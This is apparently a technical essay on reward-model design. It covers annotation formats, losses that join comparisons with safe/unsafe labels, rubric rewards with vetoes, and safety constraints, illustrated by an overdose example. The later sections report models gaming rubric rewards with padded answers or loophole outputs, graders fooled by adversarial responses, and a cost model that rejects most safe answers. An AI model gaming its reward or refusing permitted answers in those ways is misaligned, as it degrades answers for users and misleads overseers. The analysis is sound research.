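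Turnover among voters doesn't fully explain the change. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. It is unclear from the data whether voters raised their standards or just noticed more flaws.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using other unchanged models as a reference. For each of 18 models, they used pairs that did not include that model to estimate how harsh voters were each month, then subtracted this estimate from the model's own results. The average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The repeated examples suggested earlier for checking annotators' standards could serve the same purpose, but someone would still have to decide whether the 2023 or 2024 standard was right.

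### When "neither" means "I can't decide"

Consumer researchers have found that people decline to choose for several reasons. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, argues that people are more likely to put off a choice when the alternatives are about equally attractive. Shoppers often have to work out their preferences on the spot, so a close choice is hard even when both products are good.

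The outside-option model treats every "neither" vote as a rejection of both responses. Suppose two excellent responses both deserve a score of 2. The model predicts that 6% of annotators will choose "neither". If 30% choose it because they can't decide, training will lower both scores to about 0.15, which is barely acceptable.

*Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) describes a more flexible model, in which the value of not choosing depends on the options offered and could, for example, be higher for a closely matched pair. This is more realistic, but if the value of "neither" could vary freely from pair to pair, the votes would no longer put different pairs on one scale, and the zero point would be lost again. Separate buttons for ties and abstentions, like those described earlier, seem a better solution.

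The option may also change which response people prefer. Under the multinomial logit, adding "neither" takes votes from A and B in proportion to their shares, so A's share of the remaining votes stays at 73.1%. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Rho and Lee consider it a tolerable approximation. But Dhar and Simonson (2003) found that letting people decline to choose takes a disproportionate share from middling, compromise options. *Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that a no-choice option can change what people choose even if they don't select it. Developers who add the option to an existing project should therefore check whether the old and new comparisons agree.

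Annotators also need to know what happens if they reject both responses. The parent might get a refusal, a new attempt or a referral to a pharmacist. An annotator might accept a vague answer if the alternative is a refusal but reject it if the alternative is a referral, so unclear instructions would lead annotators to apply different standards in the same dataset.

### Asking two questions

When an annotator chooses "neither", the dataset loses the ranking of the two responses. Brazell, Diener and colleagues describe the same problem in market research in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (2006). Offering a no-choice option makes a survey more like real shopping, but a person who selects it gives no information about which product is more attractive. In their solution, called a dual-response design, people first choose among the products as if they had to buy one, then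 choose again with the option of buying nothing.

For reward data, the annotator would first choose A or B and then say whether the chosen response is acceptable. The annotator would record the painkiller pair as "A is better, but not acceptable". Chen and colleagues similarly recommend a forced choice and a separate acceptability judgment on every comparison.

A three-way choice has another gap, which a dual response doesn't fix. If the annotator chooses A, the record doesn't show whether B was acceptable. B might be a correct answer that was slightly less clear, or it might recommend an overdose. When Rho and Lee describe how to turn three-way choices into test labels, a "neither" vote marks both responses as unacceptable and a vote for A marks A as acceptable, but B gets no label.

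Anchored best-worst scaling, a method from market research, would fill this gap. In standard best-worst scaling, people pick the best and worst items from a short list, which gives a ranking but no zero point. In the anchored version, which Orme describes for surveys about what matters to people, they also say whether all, some or none of the items are important. For two responses, the annotator would pick the better one and then say whether both, one or neither is acceptable.

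| The annotator's opinion | Three-way choice | Dual response | Anchored question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, both acceptable | A | A, acceptable | A, both |
| A is better, only A acceptable | A | A, acceptable | A, one |
| A is better, neither acceptable | Neither | A, not acceptable | A, neither |

The anchored question distinguishes all three cases as long as the preferred response is also the more acceptable one, which isn't always true. *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* found that people took their budget into account when deciding whether to buy a product but not when choosing their favourite. Similarly, an annotator might prefer a friendly answer with a slightly excessive dose (A) to a curt, correct one (B), and only think about safety when asked whether the answer is acceptable. "A is better, and one is acceptable" would then wrongly suggest that A is the acceptable response.

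Forcing a choice can also record preferences that annotators don't have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators with no real preference may answer just to complete the task, and that such answers tend to change when the same person sees the question again. Annotators may often have no real preference between two terrible responses. The developer could repeat some pairs to measure how often this happens, and give unstable answers less weight while keeping the acceptability judgments.

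### Longer lists

Annotators can judge more than two responses at once, but the outside-option model then predicts fewer rejections. Suppose every response to a prompt scores −1:

| Responses shown | Predicted chance of "neither" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 21% |

Part of this makes sense, since a longer list is more likely to contain something an annotator will accept. But the model assumes the noise is independent for each response, and responses from one chatbot are often nearly identical. An annotator who rejects one overdose answer will probably reject four versions of it. If annotators rejected lists of four near-identical responses 73% of the time, training would give each response a score of −2.4 instead of −1, even though they applied the same standard as they would to a single response.

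Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio*, a manual for survey software, notes that the estimated value of the "none" option varies significantly with how many product attributes a question shows. It recommends using the share of "none" answers to compare groups of people, not as an absolute measure. A developer who wants a zero point needs an absolute measure, so keeping the number of responses and the layout the same throughout a project would be sensible.

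Longer lists also make the anchored question less informative. Orme prefers four items to five or more, because people are more likely to answer that some are important and some are not when the list is longer. With two responses, this answer shows whether each one is acceptable. With four, it shows only that the best is acceptable and the worst is not, and the annotator would have to label the middle two separately.

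## Training on comparisons and acceptability labels together

If annotators judge which of two responses is better and also whether each is acceptable, the data contain both a ranking and a zero point that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. A reward model can still lose one while learning the other. The HelpSteer2 team trained a model on ratings and then on comparisons, and its scores drifted far below the rating scale. Training on both kinds of judgment at once should prevent this, because the labels keep the overall level of the scores fixed while the comparisons widen the gaps between them.

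In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model on both comparisons and acceptability labels. The model gives more harmful responses higher scores, and zero is meant to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The team used it to limit harm while training a chatbot to be more helpful.

### What the annotators recorded

Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and misinformation about safety. They labelled it safe if it posed no risk in any category and unsafe otherwise. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, ranking the responses in each pair once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

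Annotators would probably have marked both overdose answers to the parent's painkiller question unsafe. They might then have judged the clear answer both more helpful and more harmful because it is easier to follow. Asking only which answer was better would have forced them to weigh helpfulness against harm. When Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference, annotators agreed with each other 61.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness alone and 66.5% for harmlessness alone.

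The labels cover only harm, so the data can show that an answer is dangerous but not that it is useless. The team trained a separate helpfulness model on comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so its scores have no zero point.

### A loss with three terms

For each pair, write $C_h$ for the cost of the more harmful response and $C_l$ for the cost of the less harmful one. Let $s$ be +1 if a response's label is "unsafe" and −1 if it is "safe". The loss is

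$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(C_h - C_l) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_h C_h) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other two make up the loss of an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier. Suppose the cost model gives the clear overdose a cost of 2 and the muddled one a cost of 1. The table shows how the loss changes if both costs fall by 3.

| | Costs 2 and 1 | Costs −1 and −2 |
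|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Clear overdose, "unsafe" | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| Muddled overdose, "unsafe" | 0.31 | 2.13 |
| Total | 0.75 | 3.75 |

The comparison contributes the same amount either way, but the labels make the shift expensive.

Dai and colleagues point out that this is still a Bradley-Terry model. Each label acts as a comparison with an imaginary response $y_0$ that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. The probability that a response with cost $C$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C - 0)$, or $\sigma(C)$, which is the probability in the loss for an "unsafe" label. The probability that $y_0$ is more harmful is $\sigma(-C)$, which is the probability in the loss for a "safe" label.

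This gives the developer a barely acceptable reference response, $y_0$, for every prompt without anyone writing one. In the earlier picture of responses as dots and comparisons as lines, each response now has a line to a dot fixed at zero, so no free constants remain. But nobody can read $y_0$ to check whether the border of acceptability has moved with annotators' standards.

### How well the cost model ranked and classified

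The team went through three rounds of collecting data and training. They also trained a unified cost model on a balanced mix of data from all three. These are the accuracies on test data:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is more harmful | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

Since annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of harmlessness rankings, a ranking accuracy of 70–76% may be close to the best any model could do. Classification got harder after the first round, probably because the researchers began adding prompts designed to make their latest chatbot misbehave. The chatbot was also becoming safer, so more of its responses may have been near the border between acceptable and unacceptable.

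For a floor, the developer would also need to know how many of the classification errors are unsafe responses that pass and how many are safe responses that fail. At an accuracy of 86%, the 14% of responses that are misclassified could all be of either kind.

To test whether the comparisons helped, Dai and colleagues trained another chatbot with a plain safety classifier in place of the cost model. Its harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, improved much less. This makes sense, because training a classifier does little to separate the scores of two clearly unsafe responses, while the comparisons teach the cost model which is worse. With those scores, a chatbot that gives only unsafe answers to some prompt can learn to give milder ones. But the test evaluated only the trained chatbot, so it didn't measure where the cost model put its zero.

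### Llama 2's pairs

Meta had already combined comparisons with safety labels for its Llama 2 chatbots. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and said how strongly they preferred it. For the safety data, they also recorded which responses were safe:

| Preferred response | Other response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
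| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

So in more than a third of these comparisons, the winner was itself unsafe, as in the painkiller pair. Many tests of KTO turned comparisons into labels by calling the winner good and the loser bad. That is risky, because it would mislabel one response in 82% of these pairs.

Meta left out pairs in which an unsafe response beat a safe one, on the grounds that people should prefer the safer response, so there is no row for them. This makes the labels and comparisons consistent with each other, but it also removes the best evidence of whether people's preferences match the safety labels.

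Meta then added an auxiliary safety loss to the ranking loss, which trained the reward model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. The table shows the effect on the safety test set. In the last row, an unsafe response counts as caught if its score is below zero.

| | Ranking loss only | With safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| One safe, one unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
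| Both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses caught | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The labels barely changed the ranking but greatly changed the scale, as happened when the ordinal rating model was trained on "good", "normal" and "bad" labels. The jump from 73.0% to 90.4% is a little hard to interpret, though, because a model trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, so its 73.0% is partly luck. A model that scored everything below zero would catch every unsafe response, so the percentages mean little without the number of safe responses that also fell below zero.

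The reward model was also barely better than chance at ranking two unsafe responses. The Safe RLHF ablation suggests that comparisons help mainly by showing which of two bad answers is worse. If so, the signal they provide is noisy.

### Can comparisons push a safe response over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that joint training has a structural flaw. When both responses in a pair are safe, the comparison still pushes up the cost of the more harmful one, and enough comparisons might push that cost above zero.

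Their toy example has two safe responses. To make it concrete, suppose one refers the parent to a pharmacist and the other gives a correct dose with no warnings. Annotators label both safe but always judge the bare dose slightly more harmful. The example fixes the referral's cost, $C_r$, at −0.9 and asks where the cost of the bare dose, $C_d$, will settle. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the loss is

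$$\mathcal{L}(C_d) = -N\log\sigma(C_d - C_r) - K\log\sigma(-C_d)$$

At the minimum, the upward pull of the comparisons equals the downward pull of the labels:

$$N\,\sigma(C_r - C_d) = K\,\sigma(C_d)$$

Setting $C_d = 0$ gives the ratio at which the bare dose reaches the border:

$$\frac{N}{K} = \frac{\sigma(0)}{\sigma(C_r)} = \frac{1+e^{-C_r}}{2} = \frac{1+e^{0.9}}{2} \approx 1.73$$

If comparisons outnumber labels by more than about 1.7 to 1, the model classifies a safe answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues say this happens easily, because $K$ responses to a prompt have only $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ possible comparisons. For example, five responses have 5 labels and 10 comparisons. At that 2 to 1 ratio, the bare dose's cost is about 0.1.

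The algebra is right, but the Safe RLHF loss counts labels differently. It includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so ten comparisons add 20 label terms, and each response has one label term for each comparison it appears in. With $N = K$, the equation above gives $C_d = C_r/2$, or −0.45. The bare dose stays on the safe side, as it would for any negative $C_r$.

The other problem is that nothing in the data holds the referral at −0.9. Its label and every comparison push its cost down. Suppose both costs can move, with the bare dose at $-t$ and the referral at $-2t$. For ten comparisons and only one label per response, the total loss is:

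| $t$ | Bare dose | Referral | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 3.57 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 1.41 |
| 5 | −5 | −10 | 0.07 |

As $t$ grows, the loss approaches zero. The model still scores both responses as safe and the bare dose as the more harmful one, so it satisfies every judgment. The same is true for any number of comparisons, because safe responses can differ in harmfulness and there is always room below zero for another score.

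The toy result therefore depends on something keeping the costs from falling. The less room the referral has, the fewer comparisons it takes to push the bare dose over the line:

| Lowest cost the referral can reach | Comparisons per label needed |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.7 |
| −2 | 4.2 |
| −4 | 28 |
| −6 | 202 |

In practice, costs can't fall indefinitely. Dai and colleagues trained for only two passes through the data, and from the second round they added a weak penalty of 0.01 times the squared cost. With this penalty, if the model could set each cost separately, training on one comparison and its two labels would bring the costs to about −4.5 for the referral and −2.0 for the bare dose. A developer who forced costs into a narrow range, or who counted each label once while using every possible comparison, would have more reason to worry, but could easily respond by giving the label terms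 more weight.

A real network can't set each response's cost separately, because similar texts tend to get similar costs. It may therefore give some safe responses a cost above zero, but a plain classifier can make the same mistake.

Pandit and colleagues give another example, in which a safe response has a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one has a cost of 2.609. Both costs are on the correct side of zero, but the paper reports a loss of 12.2. This figure is wrong because the calculation puts the safe response where the Safe RLHF formula puts the more harmful one. With the responses in the correct positions, the loss is 0.44.

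### When one score can carry both judgments

Joint training makes sense if the comparisons and the labels both depend on a single underlying quantity. Statisticians have built models of this kind for panels of judges who both rank and rate items. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) assigns each item a quality $p$ between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. An item's rating follows a binomial distribution with probability $p$, so on a scale from 0 to 4 the average rating is $4p$. The chance that item 1 ranks above item 2 is $\sigma(\theta(p_2 - p_1))$, where $\theta$ measures how consistent the rankings are.

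As in the ordinal model, the ratings anchor the scale. The rankings help to order items whose ratings are close.

The Safe RLHF loss has no counterpart to $\theta$, so one point of cost has to mean the same thing in both kinds of judgment. A response with a cost of 1 has a 73% chance of being labelled "unsafe", and a response whose cost is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of being judged more harmful. If annotators are much steadier at labelling than at ranking, or the reverse, the same scale can't fit both. Multiplying the cost gap by a learned $\theta$ would fix this with one extra parameter.

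Different people can supply the two kinds of data. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) applies a similar model to panels that review grant proposals. The model requires only that the panel's consensus ranking follow the same order as the underlying scores, so individual judges may contradict themselves or each other.

Combining comparisons and acceptability labels causes problems when they rank answers differently. Suppose a developer combines safety labels with comparisons of overall quality. Annotators prefer a friendly answer with a slightly excessive dose to a curt, correct one, but they label the friendly answer unacceptable and the curt one acceptable. If acceptable answers should score above zero and unacceptable ones below, no pair of scores can satisfy all three judgments. With one comparison and one label per answer, the loss is lowest when both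 answers score 0, so the scores don't show which answer is acceptable or which one people prefer. With two comparisons and one label per answer, the friendly answer scores 0.42 and the curt one −0.42, so a cut-off at zero accepts the answer with the excessive dose and rejects the correct one.

Pandit and colleagues feared this kind of conflict, but it comes from asking annotators about two different things. Dai and colleagues largely avoided it by basing both the labels and the rankings in the cost model's data on harm. Before training a joint model, a developer could count the pairs in which annotators preferred an unacceptable response to an acceptable one. If there are many, scoring the two qualities separately would be safer than deleting those pairs.

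### Tests by a competing team

Pandit and colleagues also compared the Safe RLHF cost model with their own, which they trained only on safe/unsafe labels. They ran both models on two chatbots' responses to 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the responses that each model passed.

| Responses from | Cost model | Passed | Confirmed safe | Found unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF chatbot | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
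| Safe RLHF chatbot | Label-only | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| Rival chatbot | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| Rival chatbot | Label-only | 898 | 842 | 56 |

The Safe RLHF cost model must have rejected at least 628 safe responses from the Safe RLHF chatbot. In a separate example, it gave an unsafe score to a reply that refused to explain social engineering and called the practice dangerous and unethical. The team thinks the model reacts to alarming words rather than the response's meaning.

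About 9% of the responses that each model accepted from the Safe RLHF chatbot were unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted far fewer responses, so it made only 8 of these false acceptances, compared with 72 for the other model. It would have done better if the only aim were to keep harmful answers from users, but it would have shown them almost no answers at all.

The other test used XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The harmless prompts count for 70% of the score and the harmful ones for 30%.

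| Judge | Safe RLHF chatbot's responses | Rival chatbot's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Label-only cost model | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Human experts | 0.89 | 0.92 |

These scores apparently measure how often each judge found that the chatbot had responded properly, by answering a harmless prompt or refusing a harmful one, so a judge that approved of everything would score 1. They don't seem to measure accuracy, because the human experts would then score 1. The label-only model's score is much closer to the experts', but similar scores don't show that they approved of the same responses.

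Both tests warrant caution because the team was evaluating a competitor to its own method. The 1,000 prompts also came from the same collection as the label-only model's 2,500 training examples, which the team built partly because existing cost models made mistakes on text with alarming words. In addition, the label-only model started from Llama 2's chat version, which had already received safety training, while the Safe RLHF cost model started from the older, untuned LLaMA.

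A further test removes one of these differences. Pandit and colleagues retrained their model on the Safe RLHF training data and tested both models on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data:

| | Safe RLHF cost model | Label-only cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses passed | 44 of 466 | 444 of 466 |
| Unsafe responses caught | 534 of 534 | 526 of 534 |
| Overall accuracy | 57.8% | 97.0% |

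An accuracy of 57.8% is very hard to reconcile with the 85–96% that Dai and colleagues reported. They also found that their unified cost model scored about half the responses of Alpaca-7B, the chatbot they started from, above zero and about half below. Crowdworkers labelled 53% of Alpaca's responses harmful, so the zero seemed to be in about the right place. A model that rejected nearly everything would have put nearly all of the responses on the same side of zero.

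The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. The cut-off may be misplaced. If it is too low, even a model that orders responses well will reject most safe responses along with every unsafe one. Counts at a single cut-off can't distinguish such a model from one that has learned the wrong thing.

The two teams' ablations also conflict. Pandit and colleagues kept the Safe RLHF training method but substituted their label-only cost model, and the share of the chatbot's responses that humans judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. A cleaner experiment would train one base model on the same responses with and without the comparisons, then count false acceptances and false rejections. The released Safe RLHF model may well have a badly placed zero on some data, but the present evidence does not show that the comparisons caused it.

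### Graded labels and a margin for unsafe responses

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to prompts with images. Plain safe/unsafe labels worked less well there because annotators noticed different parts of an image and labelled responses inconsistently. The team therefore graded unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. They also defined a seven-point safety scale that, unlike most rating scales, has a zero point with a stated meaning. Harmful responses get −1 to −3, a bare refusal gets 0 or 1, and a refusal that explains the dangers gets 2 or 3.

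The team trained a separate filter to detect harmful content, which was 85% accurate with graded labels and 78% accurate with plain ones. With graded labels, it wrongly flagged 20% of safe content, down from 47%, but missed 13% of harmful content, up from 7%. The graded version is therefore less strict, and a developer who wanted to enforce a minimum standard would probably need to adjust its cut-off.

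In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) use a joint loss for tasks such as robot navigation. Annotators compare two recorded runs and label each one safe or unsafe, and each label again acts as a comparison with an imagined borderline case. They are concerned that a cost model can rank every run correctly and give each cost the correct sign, but still get the average wrong. Suppose nine runs each have a cost of −1 and a tenth ends in a crash with a true cost of 20. The average is 1.1, which is unsafe because it is above zero. If the model gives the crash a cost of 5, every ranking and label is still correct, but the average is −0.4 and the robot appears safe.

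Li and colleagues expect this to happen often, because one accident tends to lead to others, which makes the worst runs far worse than the rest. They replace $\sigma(C)$ with $\sigma(C - \delta)$ in the loss for unsafe runs, where $\delta$ is a positive margin, so that training keeps pushing an unsafe run's cost up even after it passes zero. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, and they report safer behaviour and higher rewards than with earlier methods.

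But the developer chooses the size of the margin, so the annotators' judgments don't determine how bad the worst runs look. The margin also changes which runs have a cost of 0. Under the ordinary label loss, a run that half of annotators call unsafe has a cost of 0. With $\delta = 2$, that run has a cost of 1, and a run has a cost of 0 when only 36% of annotators call it unsafe.

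## Whether a learned threshold works as a floor

If the score adds up several qualities, an answer that fails badly on one of them can still clear the threshold by scoring well on the others. So even with the threshold in the right place, a developer can show a parent an answer that recommends an overdose.

Suppose graders give each answer 0 to 4 points for correctness, clarity, completeness, relevance and friendliness. The table applies three rules to three answers.

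| Answer | Points | Average | Minimum of 2 on every criterion | Average, with a veto if correctness is below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written overdose | 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.2 | Rejected | 0 |
| Decent answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | Accepted | 3.0 |
| Correct but curt | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | Rejected | 3.4 |

The plain average ranks the answer with the overdose above the decent answer. Raising the threshold to 3.1 makes this worse, because it rejects the decent answer and keeps the overdose. Requiring a minimum score on every criterion, as in Simon's rule for choosing a job, rejects the overdose, but it also rejects the curt answer, which might be fine to show a parent. The veto avoids that if the developer knows which criteria need one.

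Giving correctness more weight is a poor substitute for a floor, because a weight heavy enough to rule out badly incorrect answers makes correctness dominate at every level, not only below a certain point. With more than 25% of the weight on correctness, the decent answer beats the overdose. But to guarantee that no answer with 0 or 1 for correctness outranks one with at least 2, the developer has to give correctness more than 80% of the weight. An answer with 4 for correctness and 0 for everything else then outranks one with 3 for correctness and full marks elsewhere.

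A reward model trained on overall preferences can make the same trade-offs, even though nobody chose the weights. Accept/reject labels are safer in this respect. If annotators reject every response that recommends an overdose, however well written, the labels contain the floor and the model can learn it, though only as accurately as it learns anything else.

### Rewards from written criteria

Developers face this choice openly in rubric-based training. They prepare a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and a language model acting as grader checks which ones a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an ordinary right-or-wrong check as a rubric with a single criterion. With several criteria, the usual reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

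$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes the advantages of this sum. Early in training, when nearly every response is flawed, partial credit still separates bad responses from half-decent ones. Independent mistakes by the grader also tend to average out. But a response that misses an element loses only that element's weight. If the correct dose is worth 3 points out of 10, a response that recommends an overdose but meets every other criterion still gets 0.7.

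### How a sum went wrong in medicine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the results of training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with this kind of reward. The model's score on the detailed kind of criteria used in training ("coverage") rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training ("appropriateness") fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in about 66% and 94% of comparisons.

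In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, so a model that did both would get a higher reward overall.

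Their remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$. Meeting one more criterion adds the group's points multiplied by the chance that the response also meets the rest of the group. If that chance is 20%, meeting an easy extra criterion adds a fifth of the group's points on average, and if the chance is zero, it adds nothing. Each group also has a "failure clause" that cancels its points if the response does something specific, such as delaying urgent care.

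| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same, with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall grade for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

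Grouping clearly helped, and changing the weights did not. But strictness may not be the reason, because partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, and so did a single overall grade. None of the better rewards gives separate credit for each criterion. The experiment is good evidence against adding up separate criteria, but much weaker evidence for vetoes.

Even with the full method, the trained model scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The reward still adds up the group scores, so a high score in one group can offset a failure in another. The trained model's answers were also still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

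### Vetoes and gates

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a veto more directly. During training, a judge model compares the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference response that GPT-4.1 wrote. If the top response seems to exploit a loophole in a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that carries a veto. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the model returned Python code, which met the criterion of being "a script". The judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script.

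The reward is the share of criteria met, multiplied by $s_j$ for every criterion $j$ that carries a veto:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{j} s_j$$

If a response meets nine of ten criteria but the one it fails has a veto, it gets 0 instead of 0.9. The table shows results on three chatbot benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
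| Added criteria, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Added criteria with a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Same, but the judge sees no reference | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto beat averaging on all three benchmarks. These scores measure the general quality of the answers, not how often the model still broke a criterion with a veto.

The last row shows the danger of using the judge without a reference. Human reviewers agreed with its decisions about loopholes 99.1% of the time when it had a reference, but only 67.1% when it did not. Without the reference, two of the three scores fell below those for training with fixed criteria. This result is consistent with Li and colleagues' warning that a veto amplifies the harm from a wrongly specified criterion.

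*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto for questions about images. Its rubrics include "pitfalls", such as common hallucinations, and a response that falls into one loses its credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. Training with the full method beat training on final answers alone, but the two differ in much more than the veto.

Other systems have softer rules. *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, has "non-negotiable" criteria. Breaking one gives the agent a penalty score on that dimension, but the total is still a weighted average of all the dimensions. Suppose three equally weighted dimensions are each scored from −1 to 1, and the penalty is −1. An agent that breaks a criterion on one dimension but gets full marks on the other two still gets a total of 0.33.

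*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates essential criteria from additional ones. A response gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. This gate is much stricter, but an earlier step can weaken it. To tell similar responses apart, the system first stretches each criterion's scores within a group of responses to the same prompt. If no score exceeds the threshold, the formula stretches the scores to run from 0 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The gate counts 0.5 as partly met, so the response that scored 0.3 can pass if it fully meets the other essential criteria. Whether it passes then depends on how it compares with the other responses in the group. This can't happen when a criterion only allows scores of 0 and 1.

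### When the grader makes mistakes

Vetoes are less robust to grading errors than sums, which average the errors out. Suppose a grader has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a perfect response on each of ten criteria, and the errors are independent. If every criterion carries a veto, the grader rejects about 40% of perfect responses. If the ten scores are averaged instead, a single error lowers a perfect response's reward by a tenth. A developer should therefore probably keep the list of vetoes short.

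If a grader passes an unacceptable response, training can teach the model to produce more like it. Yu and colleagues' grader was 95.0% accurate on ordinary responses. When they tested it on deliberately bad ones, it wrongly gave credit to 1.5% of irrelevant responses, 5.6% of plausible wrong answers and 18.0% of responses designed to fool it. The last figure is the most worrying for training, because reinforcement learning also searches for responses that get undeserved credit.

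### From every response to the average

A veto can be applied to each response as it appears, but training a chatbot never to produce an unacceptable one is harder, because nobody can check everything it might write.

Dai and colleagues begin *Safe RLHF*'s training stage with a strict goal. Using the cost model described earlier, where a positive cost means unsafe, they want to maximise helpfulness on the condition that

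$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

They note that guaranteeing this for all responses is difficult with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The developer can raise the constant $d$ to be more cautious. Suppose $d$ is 0, 90% of the chatbot's responses cost −1 and the other 10% cost 9. The average is

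$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 9 = 0$$

The chatbot meets the limit even though one in ten of its responses is clearly harmful. Setting $d$ to 1 rules out this case, but not one in which the safe responses have a cost of −3, because the average is then −1.8.

Here a harmless limerick for one user can offset a response that would give someone else's child an overdose. How much a safe response can offset is also partly arbitrary, because the cost model's training can keep pushing the costs of safe responses further below zero without changing any label or ranking. If the cost assigned to limericks falls from −1 to −3, the chatbot can give more harmful answers and still meet the threshold, although the limericks are no safer.

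The developer could stop this by counting only positive costs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] \le 0$$

An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero, ignoring cases with zero probability. This limit is therefore as strict as the original goal. The example chatbot fails it, with an average of 0.9. A real chatbot would almost certainly fail it too, so the developer would have to allow an average slightly above zero.

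### What the average limit achieved

To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues subtract $\lambda$ times the average cost from the average reward. They raise $\lambda$ when the chatbot exceeds the limit and lower it when the chatbot is safely below. They also tried seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and values of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than adjusting $\lambda$ during training.

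Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original chatbot's responses harmful, but only 2.45% after three rounds of training. People also rated the final chatbot as considerably more helpful. Individual harmful responses therefore fell sharply even though the limit applied only to the average. The limit doesn't explain the whole drop, because each round also added new annotations and, after the first, harder prompts. The remaining 2.45% is about one response in 41, on prompts chosen largely to test safety.

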